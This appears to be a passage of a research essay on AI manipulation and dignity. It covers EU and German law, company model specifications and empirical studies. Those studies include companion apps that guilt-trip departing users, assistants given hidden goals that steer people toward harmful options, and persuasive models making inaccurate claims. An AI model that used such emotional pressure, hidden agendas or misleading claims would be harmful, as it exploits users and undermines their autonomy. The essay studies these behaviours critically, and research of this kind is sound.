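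The training objective shows what a system had an incentive to do. Carroll and colleagues recommend drawing a causal influence diagram, which links the system's decisions to features of the world and then to the reward. The system has an incentive to influence somebody if a path from decision to reward runs through that person. For the companion, the path might go from the plea to the man's guilt, then to a longer conversation and a higher reward. A system rewarded over months also has more opportunity to make someone dependent than one rewarded reply by reply.

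A system with an incentive to manipulate may not act on it, because training may have been too short or the data too limited. A system may also manipulate people despite having a harmless objective, for example by pleading in ways it learned from novels. The auditor therefore needs to examine the training data as well as the objective. Training on people's approval is also risky because, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, raters may approve of an authoritative tone even when the information is wrong.

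A deployer's instructions to its chatbot are the closest thing to a written maxim. "When a user says goodbye, give him a reason to stay" would almost amount to admitting that the company treats the user as a means. But "be warm and engaging" could come from a decent company or a cynical one. A company can also end up with a chatbot that pleads with users to stay, without ever writing that instruction, by testing several versions and keeping the one whose users stay longest. So an auditor should ask which versions the company rejected and why. If it rejected a version that simply said goodnight because users then logged off, that decision is better evidence of its aims than any instruction.

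The third kind of evidence comes closest to Kleingeld's idea of consent as a limiting condition, because it shows what happens when consent is missing. An auditor could simulate users who say goodnight and vary what works on them, so that some ignore guilt but can't resist gossip. A companion that repeats its plea to all of them may just be imitating the way people talk. But if it stops pleading with the users who ignore guilt and hints at a secret instead, it is adjusting its behaviour to keep its influence, which Carroll and colleagues would count as a sign of planning.

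This still doesn't show intent. Under one definition, which Henry Ashton modelled on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. The companion could have said goodnight, it receives the man's next message, and longer conversations raise its reward. It is much harder to establish whether the companion foresees that he will stay, because that requires evidence about the model's internal workings.

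Studying refusals also can't reveal whether a deployer made its system stop out of respect for users or to avoid losing them. The method works only when users refuse, and the anxious voter can't refuse profiling she doesn't know about.

The best evidence for judging a company is probably its instructions and its records of rejected versions. Outside researchers will seldom see either, so they will have to rely mostly on how the system responds when a user says no.

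### How dignity reaches private companies

German constitutional law starts instead with who has the duty to respect dignity. Article 1 binds the state, so dignity can only indirectly affect what the companion's maker may do.

The state has to protect dignity as well as respect it, so it may have to act when private parties threaten it. The Constitutional Court developed this duty in its 1975 judgment on abortion, which required the state to protect unborn life even against the pregnant woman's wishes. This duty falls on the state, so the man in the farewell case couldn't sue the company under Article 1. He could complain that parliament had failed to protect him, but lawmakers normally have wide discretion about how to provide protection, so he would be likely to succeed only if the existing protection was plainly inadequate.

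Constitutional rights also influence how judges interpret private law. The leading decision is *Lüth* (1958), about a man who had called for a boycott of a film by the director of a notorious Nazi propaganda film. The Constitutional Court held that civil judges must read general clauses, such as those about good morals, in the light of basic rights. Dignity entered the Benetton dispute through such a clause in competition law. Someone who bought a subscription because his AI companion begged him to might argue that the contract offends good morals. He could cite the Constitutional Court's view that freedom of contract requires the conditions of free self-determination to exist in fact. *Algorithmische Differenzierung und Diskriminierung aus Sicht der Menschenwürde*, Orwat's essay on algorithmic discrimination, quotes this view in discussing companies that have more power than their customers.

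Orwat cites *Right to be Forgotten I* (2019), in which the Constitutional Court said that basic rights may bind a private company almost as strictly as the state, or even equally, if the company is similarly dominant. The judges had in mind companies whose services people need for public debate or everyday life and can hardly use without handing over personal data. A general assistant on which most of the country relied for its news might fit that description, though one companion app among dozens doesn't. But the decision was about people's control over information about themselves. Judges can weigh that right against a company's rights, but they can't weigh dignity in the same way.

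It is also unclear how much profiling alone affects dignity. Orwat reports that two legal scholars, Martini and Nink, think analysing someone's data doesn't deny her status as a subject, and that an automated decision denies it only if it burdens her without giving her a proper chance to contest it. By this standard the anxious voter has no complaint, since the party's chatbot makes no decisions about her. Orwat is more worried about systems that infer emotions and character from trivial data, because a company can use them to find out how badly someone needs its service and exploit that need.

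A German judge could apply all these rules without deciding whether a chatbot has intentions, because the company is the one that makes the contract and owes the duties. But the man in the farewell case bought nothing that evening, so there is no contract for a judge to set aside.

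## Do current AI rules rely on dignity or on narrower criteria?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, could help the man in the farewell case even if he had no contract. Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulative AI systems whether or not the user has bought anything. The ban applies to deployers and to providers, the Act's word for developers.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the fullest official account of the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission gives dignity as a reason for the ban. It wants to prevent manipulation by systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is close to Dürig's sentence. But a regulator who wants to stop a chatbot doesn't have to show that it reduced anyone to a tool.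 The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide to the Act, also gives dignity as a reason for the ban and then lists conditions that don't mention it.

The Commission also calls individual autonomy an essential aspect of dignity. On that view, a rule that protects people's decisions protects their dignity too, even if it doesn't mention dignity.

### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

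A system falls under the ban only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
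4. The distorted behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, such as by flashing images too quickly to notice. The European Commission also counts "misdirection" as subliminal, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook other content. This category is much broader than hidden images and might include a chatbot that shows burglary figures to one voter and plans for a park to another.

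The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". The Commission takes it to cover techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. Despite the word "purposefully", no person needs to have intended the manipulation. A system may have learned it from its training data, as Carroll and colleagues warned in a paper that the Commission cites. European lawmakers thus avoid the question of whether a chatbot can have a maxim. But the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and it is hard to say whether a plea that a companion picked up from old novels is learned or incidental. The hobbyist who gave such a companion away may also fall outside the ban, because placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free, as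 the Bundesnetzagentur explains.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people. According to the European Commission, an AI system that occasionally generates false information doesn't normally count as using them if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission is stricter about systems for sensitive settings such as health.

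The ban also covers cases where people notice an attempt to influence them but can't control or resist it, according to Recital 29 in the Act's explanatory preamble. This is an advantage over theories that define manipulation as hidden influence, which don't easily account for the farewell case.

The third condition requires a substantial effect on someone's decision. The Commission says an informed decision involves knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Few people who talk to a companion chatbot know the last of these, so the scope of the condition depends heavily on the meaning of "appreciably". Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, an approach taken from consumer law. If a system tailors its messages very closely, they may consider a particular individual instead.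 They don't have to prove that the technique changed anyone's decision, only that it was likely to.

"Significant harm" can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort don't count. Brief and reversible effects might not count either, unless they happen often.

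The Commission says regulators should read all the prohibitions in Article 5 narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedom and lead to the highest fines. These can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The drastic consequences of finding a violation also help explain why Germany's Constitutional Court reads the dignity clause narrowly.

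### Lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as transparent and respectful of autonomy. Lawful persuasion involves giving people relevant and accurate information, explaining the system's purpose, and helping them evaluate what they hear. It can also appeal to emotion, so it is broader than rational persuasion. Manipulation mostly relies on covert techniques and leads people to decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play".

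Consent can determine whether a technique counts as manipulation. In the Commission's example, an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language isn't manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree. German interrogation law, by contrast, forbids hypnosis even if the suspect requests it. The Commission's position is closer to that of the German judges who in 2020 let people decide for themselves about assisted suicide than to that of the judges who banned the peep show.

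Parts of the Commission's description are less helpful. The Commission says that manipulators often benefit at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns both parties' interests. But manipulation can also benefit the person being manipulated, as when the health assistant lies to the smoker to frighten him into quitting. The Commission also treats compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. That makes sense for a regulator, but a developer can't use it to work out what manipulation is. According to *Recital 29*, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, such as advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation.

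Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first may fall under the ban because it uses emotional cues to influence users' feelings and opinions, makes them dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The second is also designed to seem human and keeps users more engaged, but it falls outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A rater with a single transcript from each could have trouble telling them apart, because much of the difference lies in what happens to users over months.

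### Enforcement and new proposals

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing it. The Commission has separate powers over the general-purpose models that many chatbots run on. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Commission lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks it will watch for (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic followed hacking by the companies' AI agents, which has little to do with persuasion (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

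Consumer law may soon give the man in the farewell case more protection than the AI Act does. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. Article 10(1), as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would forbid companies to run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". This ban would not require significant harm.

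The proposal also contains a blacklist of designs that would always be unlawful. These include repeatedly trying to get people to reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*) and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). It wouldn't matter that the man bought nothing, since the draft counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clarification in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. However, the companion pleads only once, and its owner could argue that a sentence in a conversation isn't part of an interface.

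Article 17 of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions, and mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default, but rejected this partly out of concern for business models and consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, and worries that companies could use the switch to defend manipulation. That worry is reasonable, because users who never found the switch haven't agreed to let a chatbot make them feel guilty.

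The proposal would also let regulators consider any circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which might include severe loneliness. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act is narrower, banning harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they are due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission says that loneliness isn't one of these, though exploiting it might still violate Article 5(1)(a).

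The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would give children more protection. AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The same difficulty arises with the AI Act's two companion apps.

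### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Unlike the AI Act, the convention includes dignity in its operative text. Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy in activities throughout the life of an AI system.

The explanatory report to the convention comes close to the object formula. It warns against dehumanising people, undermining their agency or reducing them to "mere data points". It also warns against making AI systems seem human in a way that interferes with dignity. The companion arguably does this when it claims to have been looking forward to the evening. Like the Commission, the report treats autonomy as an aspect of dignity.

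But Article 7 addresses states, not chatbots or the companies that run them, and it lets each state choose its measures. The convention also gives states more freedom in how they deal with private companies than with public authorities. A state could cite a ban like the EU's as one of its measures, and a particular reply would then again be tested for techniques, distorted decisions and harm. Article 7 can rely on dignity alone because nobody has to apply it to a transcript.

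### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

A company that writes a specification has to give the model criteria it can apply. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, says Claude should not influence people with techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a self-check, the constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, "something has likely gone wrong".

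None of this requires harm or mentions using people. Under a separate rule, which operators (Anthropic's term for deployers) can't switch off, Claude should refuse to demean or disrespect users in ways they wouldn't want. That rule would cover the assistant that sneers at a woman's education while respecting her choice about the flu jab. Anthropic therefore handles insults and manipulation separately, much as the discussion of Macklin suggested a developer should.

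OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Dignity isn't one of them, although human agency partly overlaps with it. OpenAI wants the model to serve what people value and to treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of that. It says more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

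A version from February 2025 was more specific about technique. It told the model never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and listed psychological manipulation, "concealment of relevant facts" and "selective emphasis" as possible means of steering. That test depends on whose agenda the influence serves, whereas Anthropic's depends on whether the model would be comfortable disclosing the influence. In the campaign case, the burglary figures serve the party's agenda and not the model's, so the 2025 sentence wouldn't by itself forbid them. They might still fail Anthropic's test, because a model might well be uncomfortable telling the voter why she was reading about burglary.

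### Disclosure as a rule of conduct

The model can answer Anthropic's question by imagining a disclosure, without having to make one. It can do this before it replies, even if it doesn't know why the deployer wants the conversation to continue. Few of the philosophical accounts of "merely as a means" can be applied so early.

Kant proposed a similar test for politics. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim couldn't survive being made public.

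The test works well on the clear cases. Suppose the companion added, "I'm saying I'll be lonely because people who hear that tend to stay longer." The plea would probably lose its force, and the man might be annoyed. The health assistant could hardly tell the smoker that it had exaggerated his risk to frighten him. The vaccination assistant could tell the woman that it was listing these reasons because they were true and might change her mind, without weakening its case.

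It also produces false positives and false negatives. It would flag an assistant that helps to plan a surprise party, because the assistant hides something from the guest of honour, though this does her no wrong. The companion app that openly threatens to delete two years of conversations would pass, because it hides nothing. The false negative matters less if the question is only meant to detect manipulation, since an open threat is coercion, but it shows that a developer needs other rules as well.

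A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on what the persuader is "comfortable" with, so the question helps only a model that already has fairly good values. A campaign strategist may be proud of his microtargeting and happy to explain it to anyone. A developer could likewise train a model to feel, or at least report, no discomfort about anything, and that model would pass every time.

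The model could instead apply one of two tests that focus on the person being influenced. The first is whether the influence would still work if she knew about it, which is close to Korsgaard's test. The second is whether she would object on finding out. An evaluator could check either by telling people about the influence and seeing how they react. The two tests can give different results. After learning about the profiling, the anxious voter might still worry about burglary but be furious that a party had guessed from her typing that she was anxious. If the developer thinks secret profiling wrongs her, the second test is better.

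Deployers sometimes have legitimate secrets too, and Anthropic lets them keep their instructions to Claude confidential. Suppose the insurer behind the vaccination assistant doesn't want to be named. The model may be reluctant to disclose who runs the service, even though it would readily explain why it mentioned the risk of flu. To apply the question properly, it has to separate reluctance to reveal the secret from any reluctance to reveal how it is influencing the user. That is hard in the insurer's case, because the user might weigh the reasons differently if she knew who was paying. Anthropic presents the question as a warning sign rather than a definition, which seems right.

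### The four cases

The table assumes that each text applies to the chatbot in question, though Anthropic's constitution in fact governs only Claude.

| Case | Article 5(1)(a) | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Not banned | Allowed |
| Farewell | Probably not banned for one evening; unclear if it happens every night | Forbidden, unless the user set up the role-play |
| Campaign | Probably not banned | Probably forbidden |
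| Smoker | Probably not banned | Forbidden |

The vaccination verdicts follow from the wording. The assistant uses true and relevant reasons, impairs nobody's decision and stops when the woman declines.

In the farewell case, the companion probably uses a manipulative or deceptive technique, and the man stays when he would otherwise have gone to bed. It is debatable whether the technique appreciably impaired his ability to decide, but forty minutes of lost sleep is the kind of brief, reversible effect that the European Commission says may not be significant. If the same thing happened every night for a year, a regulator might find significant harm in his exhaustion and growing dependence, but would need his history to decide. The reply fails more easily under Anthropic's constitution, because a chatbot that says it has been looking forward to the evening all day is making an inaccurate appeal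 to emotion. The constitution exempts role-play that the user has set up, so the answer is different for the man who chose the "clingy" setting. It is a matter of judgement how much of a companion app's ordinary behaviour a user has set up by downloading it.

The campaign case needs the most judgement under both texts. One of the Commission's examples of a manipulative technique is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to an individual's personal data, and its guidelines note that under consumer law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. But it isn't clear what harm a voter suffers by voting differently. The Commission mentions wider harms to society, though mainly as something that may compound harm to individuals. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising fits better, because it allows online targeting with personal data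 only if people have explicitly consented to the data's use for political advertising. Anthropic's constitution counts false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing as deception, but someone still has to decide whether the burglary figures gave the voter a false impression or only an incomplete one.

An example in the Commission's guidelines almost settles the smoker's case. In it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. The Commission concludes that this isn't likely to cause significant harm, since the benefits to users' health outweigh some temporary stress. It adds that there are no hidden attempts to influence users beyond promoting healthy habits, although subliminal techniques are themselves hidden. By the same reasoning, the health assistant would be allowed to lie about the smoker's risk unless it could foresee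 that fear would seriously harm him. Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, rules this out.

So the EU ban probably covers none of the four replies, and in the smoker's case the harm condition is the only obstacle. The object formula has no harm threshold, and the German judges who considered the hijacked aircraft did not base their decision on how long the passengers had left to live. Kleingeld's version of the mere-means prohibition would condemn the farewell and campaign replies even if the first caused no distress and the second changed no vote. The harm condition also has a practical use, because a regulator can't reasonably fine a company €35 million for one sentimental sentence. A specification can be much stricter because a model that breaks it only has to write a better reply.

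The harm threshold is hardest to defend when a small wrong affects very many people. If an AI companion kept a million users awake for forty minutes each, they would lose about 670,000 hours of sleep in one night. The Commission tells regulators to consider how many people a system harms, but it also says that the effects on individuals must be significant in every case. On a strict reading, the company could still keep every user awake for forty minutes. Each of the companion's pleas would be wrong on its own under a mere-means test, and also under Anthropic's rule about accurate appeals to emotion.

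## What do existing tests of AI manipulation measure?

To enforce the EU's ban against a companion app, a regulator would need evidence of a manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm. Researchers have looked for all three in AI systems, but seldom in the same study. A rater can identify a technique by reading a transcript, but measuring the system's effect on people takes an experiment that compares those who talked to it with similar people who didn't. To measure harm, someone also has to decide which outcomes are bad for the people concerned.

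*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out that developers sometimes report several evaluations side by side as tests of persuasion, even though some measure whether a model succeeds in persuading people and others measure only whether it tries. A high score may therefore mean that a model changed many people's minds or only that it kept trying to.

### Techniques

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, and harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Honest persuasion can turn out badly, for instance if someone gives a child a nutritious meal for excellent reasons but doesn't know about the child's allergy. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite real evidence about exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. Counting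 techniques is therefore easier than labeling whole conversations.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for manipulative techniques in companion apps' replies to goodbyes, like the reply in the farewell case. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

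In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied, like the companion in the farewell case, that leaving would hurt it. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It promotes wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation. A company's aims may therefore affect whether its app manipulates users, but one app is weak evidence.

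Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques. In the experiments on public policy, they gave the model a position to argue for and hid this goal from participants. They told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques, and told the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A second language model checked every reply for eight techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. It found at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other. The lower figure is probably more relevant to ordinary products, since a company is more likely to give its chatbot a sales target than to tell it to manipulate people.

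Both rates more than doubled, to 64.5 and 22.3 per cent, when a language model played the participant. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated people converse differently from real ones. The same problem may have affected the audit of companion apps, where GPT-4o played all the users.

The eight techniques would cover two of the four test cases. The companion's claim that it will be lonely is an appeal to guilt. The smoker's case counts as an appeal to fear, because the definition includes exaggerating a real danger, but a rater would need to know the true risk to notice the exaggeration. The campaign chatbot would probably pass, because the list doesn't include giving an anxious voter accurate burglary figures, no matter how the party chose those figures.

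### Effects

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, measured how much conversations with language models changed people's opinions. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average across conditions, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In one of the three experiments, the researchers asked people again a month later, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

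The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. They were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. That instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

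But the more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. With that combination, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

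The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, persuasiveness also didn't rise with the number of false claims once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models seem to have made errors mostly because they made so many claims.

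A large effect is therefore not evidence of either manipulation or rational persuasion. If the woman in the vaccination case had changed her mind and had the jab, the assistant would have influenced her by telling the truth. But somebody persuaded by 22 claims in a few minutes can hardly have checked them all.

Results also depend heavily on the comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. The control group read cards that, like the AI, argued mostly for one side. On public policy, 31 per cent of the people who started on the other side switched after reading the cards, compared with about 46 per cent after talking to a version of Gemini given only a goal and about 49 per cent after talking to a version told to manipulate.

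These figures show that a conversation with the AI persuaded more people than the cards did, but not that manipulation was the reason. The version told to manipulate used the techniques in more than three times as many of its replies, yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in their effects on policy views. Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may also have changed people's minds. To isolate the effect of manipulation, they would have needed another model that argued openly for the same conclusion using only accurate and relevant reasons.

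The results also varied by topic. Among people who weren't initially opposed to the fund the researchers were promoting, 17 per cent put at least half of their remaining money into it after reading the cards. That rose to 42 per cent with the version that had only a goal and 49 per cent with the version told to manipulate, a significant difference. But on health supplements, the version with only a goal strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. A developer who tested its chatbot only on health questions would therefore have badly underestimated its effect on investment decisions.

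A manipulative attempt can also fail. In the policy conversations, participants changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt because a participant was already resisting. But people often see through a technique or are too stubborn for it to work. The companion in the farewell case would have sent the man the same plea even if he had then gone straight to bed.

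De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such pleas by having 1,161 people chat for fifteen minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion gave each person one of six replies at random. People who got a neutral goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average. Those who read "I exist solely for you, remember?", followed by a plea not to leave, stayed for 42 seconds. People stayed longest, for 98 seconds, when the companion said it wanted to say one more thing.

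So the reply closest to the farewell case kept people for 26 more seconds, far less than forty minutes. But people in that experiment could stay for at most ten more minutes, and they had only just met the companion. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Neither experiment measured how a plea affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

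### Harm

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, designed an experiment in which most of the available choices were harmful. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o, and to either shopping decisions or emotional problems, so each of the six groups had about 40 people. Each person worked through three scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In a scenario about choosing a fitness tracker, for example, the harmful options included a tracker that probably didn't exist and one whose subscription would eventually exceed the user's budget.

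The neutral assistant tried to help. The second assistant secretly aimed to steer people to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics. In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the second assistant, 59.6 per cent with the third and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 per cent for the second assistant and 35.8 per cent for the neutral one.) In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3 per cent with the second assistant, 41.5 per cent with the third and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one.

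Sabour and colleagues infer that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm, because the list of tactics made so little difference. This goes a bit too far, since even the assistant without the list had a profile of each participant's personality and instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with it. The comparison with the neutral assistant doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden goal either, because the manipulative assistants also gave worse advice. An assistant that openly recommended the subscription might have persuaded some of the same people.

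The purchases in this experiment were imaginary, so nobody lost any money. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, supplements and charities, and say it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), in which participants also learned about the AI's hidden incentive only afterwards, avoided topics such as self-harm for similar reasons. These decisions are right, but they mean that no ethical experiment can show directly that a chatbot causes "significant harm" in the sense of the EU's ban.

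### How well do raters agree?

A count of techniques is only as reliable as the judgements used to make it. Kappa and alpha, two common measures of agreement between raters, are 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

De Freitas and colleagues report alphas from 0.91 to 1 for the different apps, which is near the maximum. But the two raters had co-written the paper and worked out the categories together from the same replies, and they analysed only the replies on which they agreed. The raters for *AI Watchdog* (2026) were its two lead authors. They looked for dark patterns, meaning manipulative design tricks, in 150 chatbot replies that an AI had written to a script. Their kappa was 0.78, but both of them found a trick in only 40 of the 51 replies that were supposed to contain one.

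People often agree less when they judge less tidy material. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three people looked for dark patterns in AI writing assistants. They agreed fairly well about tone policing (0.63) but hardly at all about sycophancy (0.11), because they had different ideas of how much agreeableness is too much. The low sycophancy score is also partly an artefact, since the raters found sycophancy almost everywhere, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

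*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns, compared an AI judge's scores with human scores for 1,680 dialogues. The paper treats the correlation of 0.459 as strong support for the judge, but it means the human scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the judge's. Before calculating the correlation, the researchers rescaled each person's scores, because some people used the whole range from 0 to 120 and others didn't. Rescaling removes differences in strictness, which matter when a developer has to set a pass mark.

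The AI judge used by Akbulut and colleagues was right about 94.8 per cent of clear cases, as labelled by experts. On difficult cases, it matched people's yes-or-no answers only 57.3 per cent of the time. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult cases, their agreement (measured by alpha) was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.046 with lay people. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned something more stable than lay opinion, and they may be right, but an alpha of 0.15 is still very low.

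Agreement between raters can improve. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), a study of tricks on websites, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.74 on a second set after the researchers clarified the borderline cases. The political study also suggests that people agree more easily about facts than about manipulation, since an AI's accuracy ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

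| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Manipulative replies to goodbyes | alpha 0.91 to 1 |
| *AI Watchdog* | Scripted dark patterns in chat | kappa 0.78 |
| *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* | Dark patterns on websites | kappa 0.52, later 0.74 |
| *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* | Dark patterns in writing assistants | kappa 0.11 to 0.63 |
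| *CogManip* | Manipulation scores, AI and humans | correlation 0.46 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Difficult cases, experts and AI | alpha 0.15 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Difficult cases, experts and lay people | alpha −0.05 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Accuracy of claims, AI and humans | correlation 0.84 |

Correlations and kappas aren't directly comparable, so the table gives only a rough picture. None of these raters had to decide whether an AI treated someone as an object or a mere means.

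### Was anyone treated as a means?

Some of the findings bear on that question anyway, but the size of an effect doesn't, because people can change their minds for good reasons and can resist attempts to use them. For example, personalisation added very little to the effect in the political study. That is reassuring for anyone who worries about elections, but Jongepier and Wieland would object to the campaign chatbot even if it never won a vote.

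Evidence about hidden goals is more relevant. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. By that definition, nearly every reply from the version of Gemini given only a goal might count, since participants didn't know it had one, whereas the count of techniques identified 8.8 per cent. This definition is closer to the mere-means prohibition, which is about whose ends a conversation serves. It would also cover an insurer that uses a truthful vaccination assistant to save money without saying so.

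In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the assistants' instructions come close to a written maxim for using people, since they award the assistant 100 points for getting someone to choose the hidden target. People also had little chance to refuse. In the shopping scenarios, 13 per cent of those with the second assistant and 29 per cent of those with the third mentioned signs of a hidden motive, though nobody had asked them directly. But the researchers wrote the instructions for an experiment, so the results show how a company could use people and aren't evidence that any company does.

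The goodbye experiments come closest to testing what an AI does when someone refuses. De Freitas and colleagues found that people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In 250 conversations where people answered a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. These findings weaken the suggestion, raised under Parfit's test, that the man in the farewell case had good reason to stay because he was enjoying himself. The experiments don't show why the commercial apps send such replies, and finding that out would take company records.

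These studies measure consent only indirectly. A researcher could tell people afterwards how an AI had influenced them and ask whether they minded. De Freitas and colleagues did something similar when they showed 1,137 people a single goodbye and an app's reply. They found all five manipulative replies more manipulative than a neutral one. Needy or controlling replies also made them more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it. The reply that promised one more thing did not, although it had kept people chatting the longest.

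## Can the object formula be written as a specification and scored?

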